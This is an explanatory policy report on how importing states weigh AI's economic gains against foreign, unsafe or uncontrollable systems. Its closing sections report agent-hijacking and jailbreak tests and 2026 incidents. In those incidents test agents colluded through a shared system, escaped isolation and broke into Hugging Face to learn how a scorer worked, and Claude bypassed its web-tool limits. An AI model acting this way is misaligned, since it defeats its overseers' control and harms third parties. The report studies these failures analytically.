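# How governments balance the economic benefits of AI against unsafe systems and systems that conflict with national law and values

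## The options open to a government that wants AI

Governments want artificial intelligence (AI) for economic growth, public services and increasingly defence, but companies in the United States and China make nearly all of the most capable systems. These two countries are the producer states. Every other country is to some degree an importing state, meaning that it depends on foreign models for the most capable AI.

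A foreign AI system may be unsafe, do things that national law forbids, or give answers that lean toward the values of the country it came from. Another government may also cut off the supply. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) illustrates this danger with the United States licensing order of June 2026, after which the American developer Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models for every customer in the world. But a country that refuses foreign systems loses whatever they would have contributed. How far a government can avoid both these risks and that loss depends on which parts of an AI system it controls.

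### The layers of an AI system and who supplies them

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, uses a common division of AI into five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the same supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, any of which a country might hold. Four layers matter most to a government deciding what to buy.

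The bottom layer is the chips, processors specialised for the huge amount of parallel arithmetic that AI requires. The American company Nvidia designed the chips behind more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia does not manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory that goes into them. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the machines that etch the finest features onto the silicon. So even the United States relies on foreign suppliers. China's position is weaker, because American export controls have cut its main chip designer, Huawei, off from TSMC. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power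 as Nvidia in 2026.

The second layer is data centres, the buildings that supply thousands of chips with electricity, cooling and fast connections. The United States hosts 5,427 of them, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculated from records of chip purchases that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

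The United States and China are often said to hold 90% of the world's AI computing power. That figure comes from Epoch AI's count of large chip clusters in May 2025, in which the United States had about three-quarters and China 15%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The first figure covers large clusters and the second covers deliveries, so the drop from 90% to 82% is not evidence that the rest of the world is catching up. China's share is also less certain than the US share, because smuggled chips may account for roughly a third of China's total.

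Trained models, the software that produces the answers, come next. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Washington think tank CNAS, records that American and Chinese companies developed virtually all of the top-ranked ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in the United States, and Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are among the leading developers in China. France's Mistral is the best-known developer elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

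Applications, such as the chatbot on a tax authority's website or a program that drafts a doctor's notes, are the top layer. A local firm can build one without owning any of the layers below, and many importing states concentrate on applications. CSET describes how Singapore, which has no cutting-edge AI chips of its own, works to keep control over applications, data and the rules for using them.

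Liu and Turobov note that neither a headquarters nor a factory in a country is enough to establish that its government controls that layer of the supply chain. Headquarters and production can also be in different countries. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland are linked to nine positions in the supply chain, while production on Swiss soil accounts for one. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position held by its own firms and four on its territory.

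### How developers train a model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that together turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers set these numbers in two stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (fragments of general text, each roughly a word) and predicts each next one. After every batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the errors. The model learns grammar, facts, programming and much else this way. It can then continue a text but is not yet a useful assistant, because it may respond to a question with more questions.

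Post-training, the second stage of training, sets how a model behaves and what it refuses. Developers first show the model examples of good answers to imitate, then let it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that score well. Because this stage shapes what the model refuses, developers use it to build in many of the model's safeguards, which are anything that makes a system refuse or block harmful requests. Other safeguards sit outside the model, such as a filter that screens requests before they reach it.

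A consortium led by SK Telecom both pretrained and post-trained A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, in South Korea. The pretraining data was about 10 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books and Korean documents. Pretraining took about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips, according to CNAS. The whole project, including post-training, lasted about four months.

A country can also skip most of the first stage by adapting an existing model. Singapore trained the first version of SEA-LION, its model family for Southeast Asian languages, from scratch. For the second version, it took Llama 3, a downloadable model from the American company Meta, trained it further on text in the region's languages, and then taught it to follow instructions in them (Chavez, 2024, *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*). Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an existing model costs single-digit millions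 of dollars, compared with hundreds of millions for training a frontier model in 2026 and a projected one to three billion in late 2027.

### Closed and open-weight models

Singapore could do this only because Meta had published Llama's weights. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes three degrees of openness. An open-weight model has trained weights that anyone may download and run. An open-source model also comes with its training data and code, so others can study or repeat the training. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, is available only through its developer's service, in which customers send requests to computers that the developer runs or authorises and receive answers.

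| What the buyer can do | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Test the answers, and read what the developer chooses to publish | Run any test in private and examine the weights, but rarely see the training data |
| Change | Write instructions, and make whatever adjustments the developer offers | Retrain the model freely, which includes removing its safeguards |
| Keep | Use it for as long as the developer and its government permit | Keep a working copy indefinitely, with no promise of a successor |

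The first row makes open weights look slightly better than they are. The weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them what text the model was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Some full releases exist, including a Swiss public consortium's national model, but a government that wants one of the strongest downloadable models will usually be unable to verify what data it was trained on.

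The second row is both a benefit and a risk. A government that dislikes what a foreign developer taught a model to refuse can remove those refusals with further training, but so can a criminal. As for the third row, a copy on a government's own computers stays as it was when officials tested it, whereas the developer of a closed model can change it from one week to the next.

Open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, though by less than many people assume. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On 3 December it was the best open-weight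 model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. The gap widens between open-weight releases and narrows when a new one arrives.

Three months is close to the most favourable figure available. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a government that also wanted to avoid Chinese models would have been about six months behind. On a different general index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. For cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that lag for GLM-5.3, the leader among the open-weight models compared. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. One plausible reason is that developers can train toward questions they have seen. All of these figures leave out any models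 that closed developers have built but not released.

Whether a lag of this size matters depends on the task. Sorting correspondence may never need the best model, but finding flaws in a power grid's software before an attacker does might. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance from a June 2026 workshop, distinguishes uses that need frontier AI from those for which "good enough" AI is sufficient, and describes this distinction as critical and often unresolved.

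Open-weight models also cost money to run, even when they are free to download. Kimi K3, the predecessor of Moonshot's current model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a common precision today, a single copy would fill the memory of twenty of the Nvidia chips that trained A.X K1, and serving users would take more. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestically controlled computers for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

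### Five options

With the layers and the two kinds of model in view, a government has five things it can do about a given system.

1. It can buy a foreign service, which gives it the most capable models at once with nothing to build, at the risk that the developer or the developer's government changes the terms or ends the supply.
2. It can run a foreign open-weight model on computers at home, which gives it a copy that nobody abroad can switch off, at the risk of relying on a somewhat weaker model with removable safeguards and training data it cannot examine.
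3. It can adapt a foreign open-weight model, which gives it better command of national languages and laws for a few million dollars, at the risk of inheriting faults and leanings from the original training.
4. It can build a national model from scratch, which gives it a say over the data and both stages of training, at the risk of paying a great deal for a model well behind the best, probably trained on American chips.
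5. It can keep a system out, which spares the country that system's faults, at the risk of losing its benefits while competitors, and attackers who ignore the ban, go on using it.

Few governments choose only one option. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance expects countries to negotiate assured access to foreign models and to build some capacity at home in case that access fails. By mid-2026, CNAS (2026) counted 67 countries and the European Union backing at least one AI project of their own. Of the 25 projects in CNAS's index that involve a model and disclose its foundation, 14 adapt Llama.

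A ban can also be partial. A government can block a service that a foreign company runs from abroad but still let its own agencies download and run that company's model weights. American start-ups urged US officials to recognize this distinction in July 2026, when the officials were reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban and decided against it.

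The options also compete for money, so spending on a national model leaves less for testing foreign ones. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that such testing costs tens of millions of dollars a year, including the training of skilled staff. Much of the money spent preparing for a cut-off is wasted if the cut-off never comes, but a government that spends nothing may find its hospitals and ministries dependent on a service it cannot replace. How much to spend depends on which of these risks are real and what it costs to reduce them.

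## What a country gains from using AI and from making it

A government needs to know roughly what a foreign AI system would contribute before it can judge how much risk to accept from it. Policy documents often give a single figure for the benefits of AI, which combines gains from use and gains from production. Gains from use are the extra output a country gets when its firms, hospitals and offices work with AI. Gains from production are the profits, taxes, jobs and bargaining power that come from making AI or the things AI needs, such as chips.

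A country can gain from using AI without making it, or the reverse. The Philippines makes none of the leading models, but customer-support agents there became 15% more productive on average when they had an AI assistant, according to the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026). The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC would earn just as much from each AI chip if no office in Taiwan used AI.

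The gains from producing AI already appear in growth figures. The International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* reported that demand for AI was lifting countries in the technology supply chain. By October, the IMF's strongest performers were countries with deep ties to AI hardware and little exposure to the energy shock from the war in the Middle East, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). These gains depend on very few buyers, because the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment, according to Kurtenbach's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). If those two cut back, countries that export the equipment would suffer first.

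Gains from using AI are harder to find. In April 2026 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that economic data did not yet reflect AI adoption, according to IANS's *AI boom yet to lift global productivity* (2026). The IMF's *Global Prospects and Policies* (2026) mentions one possible early sign, the unusually fast growth of US productivity since 2020, but that growth began before most firms had heard of language models. Nearly every national figure for these gains is therefore a forecast.

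### How economists estimate the gains from use

Most of these forecasts start from one multiplication:

productivity gain = share of work affected × average cost saving

Suppose AI affects a tenth of all work, measured by its cost, and makes that work 20% cheaper. The economy can then produce what it did before with 2% fewer resources, and use the resources it saves to produce more. This is a version of Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result about how savings in parts of an economy add up.

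The best-known calculation of this kind is in the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It relies on what models could do in 2023, so it is now mostly of historical interest, but it shows how such estimates are made. Acemoglu began with a rating of job tasks which implied that AI could speed up 19.9% of the work in the US economy. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of that work within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. Experiments suggested that AI cuts the labour cost of such tasks by about 27%. Labour makes up only a little over half of a task's total cost, so the saving on the total cost is 14.4%.

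4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

After ten years, total factor productivity in the United States would be 0.66% higher with AI than without it, which is about 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment.

The result is small mainly because of the 23% figure, which Acemoglu took from research on computer vision, a different kind of AI. If companies automated all of the 19.9%, the gain would be 2.9%, more than four times as large.

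*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same formula to project a much larger gain. It keeps the 19.9%, drops the 23%, and replaces the saving with a productivity effect of 175%, projected from experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers. Multiplying these two figures by labour's share of costs gives a gain of 19.9%, thirty times Acemoglu's. But the formula requires a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. If workers do 2.75 times as much work in an hour, the labour cost of each piece of work falls by 64%, and the gain is about 7%, still eleven times Acemoglu's figure. Even this assumes that every company adopts AI for every task it could speed up.

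The formula also counts only savings on work that people already do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that this leaves out the most important channel, AI's effect on research. Faster research could raise productivity year after year, while a cheaper way of answering customers saves money only once. The essay suggests that even a moderate shift toward AI in research could double productivity growth. A forecast that leaves out this effect is probably too low, but nobody has a reliable estimate of by how much.

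### Why recent estimates differ

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adds a third input, the speed at which firms adopt AI. In *AI Meets Trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) multiply the saving on each task, which they put at 30%, by the share of tasks that AI can speed up and by the ten-year increase in the share of firms using AI in their core business.

In a country where AI can speed up half of all tasks, a rise in adoption of 40 percentage points produces a gain of 30% × 50% × 40% = 6% over ten years. A rise of 5 points produces 0.75%. The OECD economists then multiply these figures by 1.5, because higher productivity tends to attract investment, which brings them to 9% and 1.1%. This example uses round numbers, but spread over ten years, the results are close to the top and bottom of the paper's central forecast for OECD countries, which is 0.1 to 0.95 percentage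 points of extra annual growth in income per person. Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States are near the top of that range, and Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom.

An earlier paper by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, estimated higher gains for countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, and gains up to 50% smaller for several other large rich economies.

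| Estimate | What it measures | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | Total factor productivity, United States | 0.07 |
| Filippucci and colleagues (2025) | Output per worker, highly exposed G7 countries | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Filippucci and colleagues (2026) | Income per person, OECD countries, central scenario | 0.1 to 0.95 |
| IMF (April 2026) | World economic growth, medium term | 0.1 to 0.8 |
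| World Bank (June 2026) | Productivity, optimistic studies of the United States | about 1 |

Forecasts differ partly because they measure different things. Output per worker rises faster than total factor productivity because it includes the effect of extra equipment. The OECD's first paper on the subject, *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), forecast a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points in total factor productivity growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points in growth of output per worker. Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity, so comparing it with the second range exaggerates the disagreement.

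The share of work that AI can speed up also depends on the country and the AI. Filippucci and colleagues estimate that, across large and rich economies, the language models of 2023 could on their own speed up between 20% of work in India and 40% in Luxembourg. With software built around those models, the range rises to 30% to 60%. Finance and information technology have many tasks that AI can speed up, while farming has few. Models can now do far more than in 2023, so even the higher range is probably too low.

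Adoption accounts for most of the difference in how much countries gain from AI. The OECD economists calculated that if every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, output per worker in the countries that gain least would grow by an extra 0.7 percentage points a year instead of 0.1.

Adoption is also the input with the worst data outside rich countries. For India, the paper's statistical method implies that 0.04% of firms use AI intensively in their core business, while informal surveys imply about 9.3%. The paper mostly uses the higher figure. Its adoption rates for Latin America are all statistical estimates, so the low forecasts for Mexico and Colombia deserve less confidence than the forecast for the United States.

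Still, poorer countries will probably gain less. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) found in *The Global Impact of AI* that the effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. According to the World Bank, AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries, where only one person in four used the internet in 2022.

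### What firms and workers report so far

Most adoption surveys count any use of AI, including a marketing team trying a chatbot. The OECD forecasts concern intensive use in a firm's core business, which is much rarer. In 2024, 14% of European firms used AI for something and about 3% used it in their core business. The American figures were 9% and 4%.

Use has grown quickly since then. By December 2026 a quarter of US businesses used AI, as did more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). But much of this use is occasional. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it daily.

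AI adoption has risen, but McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. This is weaker evidence against AI than it seems, because productivity gains need not raise profits. If every insurer cuts its costs and competition forces them all to lower their premiums, customers receive the gain and the insurers' profits barely change.

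A slow start would also fit the history of earlier technologies. The World Bank notes that electricity eventually added about 0.9 percentage points a year to European productivity growth, but only after owners had spent decades redesigning their factories around it. So current surveys cannot settle which forecast is right, but they do show how much adoption would still have to grow to reach the forecast levels. For countries such as Ireland, South Korea and the United States, Filippucci and colleagues expect core-business adoption to reach 30% by 2034 in a slow scenario and 60% in a fast one.

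When AI saves an hour of labour, the country gains only if somebody uses that hour for something else of value, a further condition that the headline figures don't show. The OECD model assumes that the employed share of the population stays constant. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, estimates that AI will improve, downgrade or eliminate around 40% of jobs worldwide, Kurtenbach reports. If many of the displaced workers stay unemployed, a country could adopt AI quickly and still fall short of its forecast.

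### What data centres and AI companies bring

Governments that want to gain from making AI often begin with data centres, whose announced costs can run to billions of dollars. The host country receives much less than that, because a large part of the cost is chips, which almost every country imports. In national accounts, $1 billion of imported chips counts as $1 billion of investment minus $1 billion of imports, so the purchase adds to the gross domestic product (GDP) of the places that made the chips but not to the host's.

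The host country keeps the spending on land, construction, electricity and staff, plus any tax. Construction employs many people for a year or two, but a finished data centre needs few. The tax revenue depends on how much tax the government waived to attract the project. If the owner is foreign, the profits count toward the host's GDP but belong to shareholders elsewhere. A finance ministry would learn more from the expected effect on national income, which excludes those profits, than from the size of the investment.

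A country with cheap electricity may still do well by selling it through data centres, as Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a report for the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments. But this works only if the electricity supply grows too, because otherwise the data centres raise prices for existing households and factories.

Data centres could also increase the gains from using AI. The OECD economists recommend them to give firms fast and reliable access to advanced models, and they use the number of data centres per person to help predict adoption. But the correlation between the two is weak evidence that building a data centre would increase adoption, since rich countries tend to have both data centres and firms that can afford AI. Offices can also use models that run abroad, as most now do.

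A successful AI developer is worth more to its home country than a data centre, because its research jobs and profits can both stay in the country. However, few developers are that successful. China's leading AI firms earn far less from AI than OpenAI and Anthropic do, although some of their models are only months behind. A government that backs a new developer cannot assume a good model will bring in a large income.

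Producing AI can also give a country bargaining power, which growth forecasts don't include. Song and colleagues argue that a country gains influence over the whole supply chain by becoming indispensable in one part of it. The Netherlands is in that position because of ASML's chipmaking machines. Countries with money and energy can gain a weaker form of bargaining power. The United Arab Emirates, for example, secured access to advanced American computing power, but in exchange it accepted US export controls and limits on working with China.

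### Whether using AI sooner matters more than making it

Song and colleagues go on to argue that, for many countries, spreading AI through the economy will bring far greater returns than joining the race to train the most advanced models. The argument needs four premises:

1. Most countries would gain more from use than they could from production.
2. A country that adopts AI late loses by it.
3. A country can rely on AI that it did not make.
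4. Users keep most of what AI saves, instead of paying it to the developer.

The gains from using AI and from making it are harder to compare than the debate's confident tone implies. Filippucci and colleagues leave the production of AI out of their model, so their forecasts cannot show which gain is larger. The case for focusing on use is strong when the alternative is building a frontier model, because training one is expensive and few developers earn much. It is weaker when the alternative is joining the hardware supply chain. Mexico, for example, is forecast to gain around 0.1 percentage points a year from using AI, and a few factories making AI equipment might plausibly match that.

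Late adoption appears to be costly. The OECD economists tested this by simulating what would happen if one country at a time did not adopt AI while all the others did. The country without AI still gained from cheaper imports, but its exporters had to compete with foreign rivals whose costs had fallen. Turkish plastics makers that did not use AI, for example, would lose sales to those abroad that did. Overall, the country gained little, and its exporters of financial and computing services were hurt the most.

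The history of computers and the internet suggests the same. These technologies added 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth between 1995 and 2005, and much less in Europe, although European firms could buy the same machines. Economists mostly attribute the gap to slower adoption in European services such as retail. But the United States was also the leading producer of the technology, so the comparison cannot fully separate the benefits of using it from those of making it.

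People disagree most about whether a country can rely on foreign AI. Critics say that a country which reorganises its offices around a foreign service remains dependent on the supplier, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its two best models in June 2026 showed that this danger is real. Song and colleagues partly agree, and want governments to keep enough capacity at home to run health care and national security if the foreign service is interrupted. Making a model at home reduces the dependence but doesn't end it. South Korea, for example, trained A.X K1 itself but used American chips.

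The critics also reply that the profits flow abroad. Suppose AI saves a firm €100 of labour and the firm pays a foreign developer €20 for it. The country keeps €80. If the developer can raise its price to €90, the country keeps only €10, but productivity statistics that ignore the payment show the same gain in both cases. The OECD forecasts assume that competition between developers keeps prices low. It has so far. Filippucci and colleagues cite evidence that the price of AI of a given quality fell by about 80% in two years.

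Open-weight models help keep it that way, because a developer cannot charge much more than what its model's advantage is worth over one the customer could download. This protection is weakest for tasks that only the best closed models can do, and for customers who have built so much around one developer's system that switching would cost more than a price increase.

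## What makes an AI system unsafe to adopt

The growth forecasts assume that AI systems do the work people give them without causing damage. A system can fail to do this in three ways. In misuse, it helps a user do harm, for example by writing software to break into a computer. In agent hijacking, the user is the victim. An AI agent, which acts through tools such as email or a web browser, reads text that an attacker has planted and follows the instructions in it instead of the user's. In overreach, nobody intends harm, but the system exceeds its instructions, perhaps by bypassing a restriction that keeps it from finishing a task.

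Each failure depends partly on the model and partly on how an organisation deploys it.

| Failure | What depends on the model | What depends on deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Whether post-training taught it to refuse | Filters on requests and answers, and checks on who may use it |
| Agent hijacking | How well it separates its user's instructions from text it is reading | What it can read, and what it can do without a person's approval |
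| Overreach | Whether it stops at a restriction or an impossible task | Isolation from other systems, monitoring and narrow permissions |

A government can avoid having its AI agents hijacked by not adopting any. Refusing to adopt a model protects a country much less from misuse, because criminals can download an open-weight model whether or not the country's ministries use it. Weak safeguards matter to a ministry that wants to offer a chatbot to the public, but otherwise they are more a reason to strengthen the country's cyber defences than to reject the model.

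### Tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, has published several evaluations of Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. To test for hijacking, it exposed agents to malicious instructions in a simulated environment. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than the American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' login details. The ratio does not show how common hijacking was, since rates of 12% and 1% would give the same ratio as 60% and 5%.

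CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, wording that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests, and the American models responded to 8%.

DeepSeek has since released V4 Pro, so the 2025 security figures describe models that the company has replaced. CAISI (2026) evaluated V4 Pro only for capability and cost. It found the model to be about eight months behind the best American models, but cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

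CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) provides newer evidence on security, from tests of a model that another Chinese company released in June 2026. CAISI planted publicly known hijacking attacks in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, choosing the most effective of 31 for each model. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models. This second test is weaker evidence because it involved only one malicious task.

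In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, and publicly available jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4.

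Weak safeguards can do more harm in a more capable model, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 is more capable than GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. One task, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two most reliable completed the attack six and seven times in ten. The test covered only cyber capability, so it does not show whether Kimi K3 is easy to hijack.

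A model that resists every known attack may still be vulnerable to a new one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Some models were far more secure than others, and more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the most robust models often worked on less robust ones, but attacks that worked on less robust models rarely worked on the most robust. A government should therefore assume that somebody can hijack any agent it buys, and limit the damage a hijacked agent could do.

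### How the results depend on the test

CAISI downloaded the weights of the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, rather than testing the services that the developers sell. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI had done the same in 2025. CAISI warns that the developers' services could produce different results, especially for security and safeguards. This is the right test for a government that plans to run the model on its own computers. If a government plans to buy the developer's service instead, the results could overstate or understate the risk, because the developer may add filters or change the model.

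To measure the most that a closed model can do, testers switch off the filters and other safeguards around it. They did this when testing the American models on the simulated company network, so an ordinary customer would probably see more refusals. CAISI left the American models' safeguards on for the misuse and hijacking tests in the GLM-5.2 report.

Those tests compared an American model with its filters to Chinese models with no added filters, because a downloaded model comes without them. A ministry could narrow the gap by adding filters to GLM-5.2. But a criminal would leave them off and could also remove the refusals that Z.ai trained into the model, so CAISI treats its misuse results as a lower bound on the danger.

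CAISI's national interest is another reason for caution. The White House's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models and to look for security flaws and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems. CAISI also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which concerns values more than safety. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the 2025 results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" that shows why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". One member of Congress hoped the results would win support for banning DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*.

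There is some evidence that this interest has not distorted the measurements. CAISI reported GLM-5.2's good results on hijacking, and it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model, although it had found the opposite for DeepSeek's models in 2025. It also committed to a set of benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results. The interest probably has more effect on which models CAISI examines and how officials present its findings. Other governments can download the same weights and run their own tests, but they cannot repeat CAISI's exactly because its hijacking test and misuse questions are private.

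Developers' own figures are not a good substitute for independent testing. Z.ai published no results on hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old, but CAISI found it level with one that was eight months old.

### The 2026 incidents with American systems

The best-documented cases of overreach involve American models. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test ran with reduced safeguards and that each agent was supposed to work alone without internet access. The test included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck, mostly on those 198, found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal system. They then reached the internet and broke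 into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, where they took full control of a server and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly aimed to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could pass tasks they could not solve. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, had six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week in July. It used AI tools for much of the reading, and it describes those tools as often unreliable.

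Woodward and Rogoyski see the incident as a failure of containment. They argue that the models followed OpenAI's instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and that OpenAI had not enforced any limits. Much of the evidence supports them. In a test that OpenAI designed afterwards, the model's tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also had monitors for the models' written reasoning but had not switched them on for the test that led to the breach. The monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

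The models' training mattered as well as the weak isolation. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a system that pursues its objective without representing what its operator intended. METR found that some agents joined the attack even though they had recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. Other agents also recognised this and declined to take part. OpenAI has since begun to train its models to stop when a task is broken or impossible.

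A second set of cases was milder but involved governments directly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported in October that Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

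A month earlier, Anthropic had assessed more serious incidents in which Claude took harmful actions during cybersecurity exercises. It considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out an attack. The October cases were milder, but they weaken that conclusion a little because Anthropic saw them in its internal use of Claude as well as in tests.

Developers of closed models can respond to such incidents by adding protections around the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A government that runs a downloaded model has to build these protections itself. It will probably need them, since Moonshot warns in its release notes, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions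 on its user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous.

### Whether foreign systems are less safe

Lutnick's claim that relying on foreign AI is dangerous gives an importing state little guidance, because American models are foreign to it too. CAISI's tests support the narrower claim that the Chinese open-weight models it had tested by July 2026 had weaker safeguards against misuse than closed American models and were easier to hijack. The gap in hijacking was much smaller for GLM-5.2 than for DeepSeek's 2025 models. Country of origin is therefore a poor guide to a particular model's security, and a judgement about one release can be out of date by the next.

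The 2026 comparison also doesn't separate the effects of nationality and openness, because all the American models in the misuse and hijacking tests were closed and all the Chinese ones had open weights. To find out how much nationality matters, an evaluator would have to compare American and Chinese open-weight models under the same conditions.

The incidents also do not show that American systems are more dangerous. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model that customers could not buy, running with reduced safeguards. The incidents are public largely because OpenAI and Anthropic investigated them and published their findings, so a developer that never looked for such behaviour would have fewer known incidents.

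Buying from a friendly country or building at home does not prevent overreach. Refusing to buy is also only a partial defence, because agents Hugging Face had not chosen to use broke into its systems.

### Safety in other languages

A model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply with the same request in another language. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, says that safety training can be less effective outside English. The problem is worst in lower-resource languages, which have little text for developers to train on.

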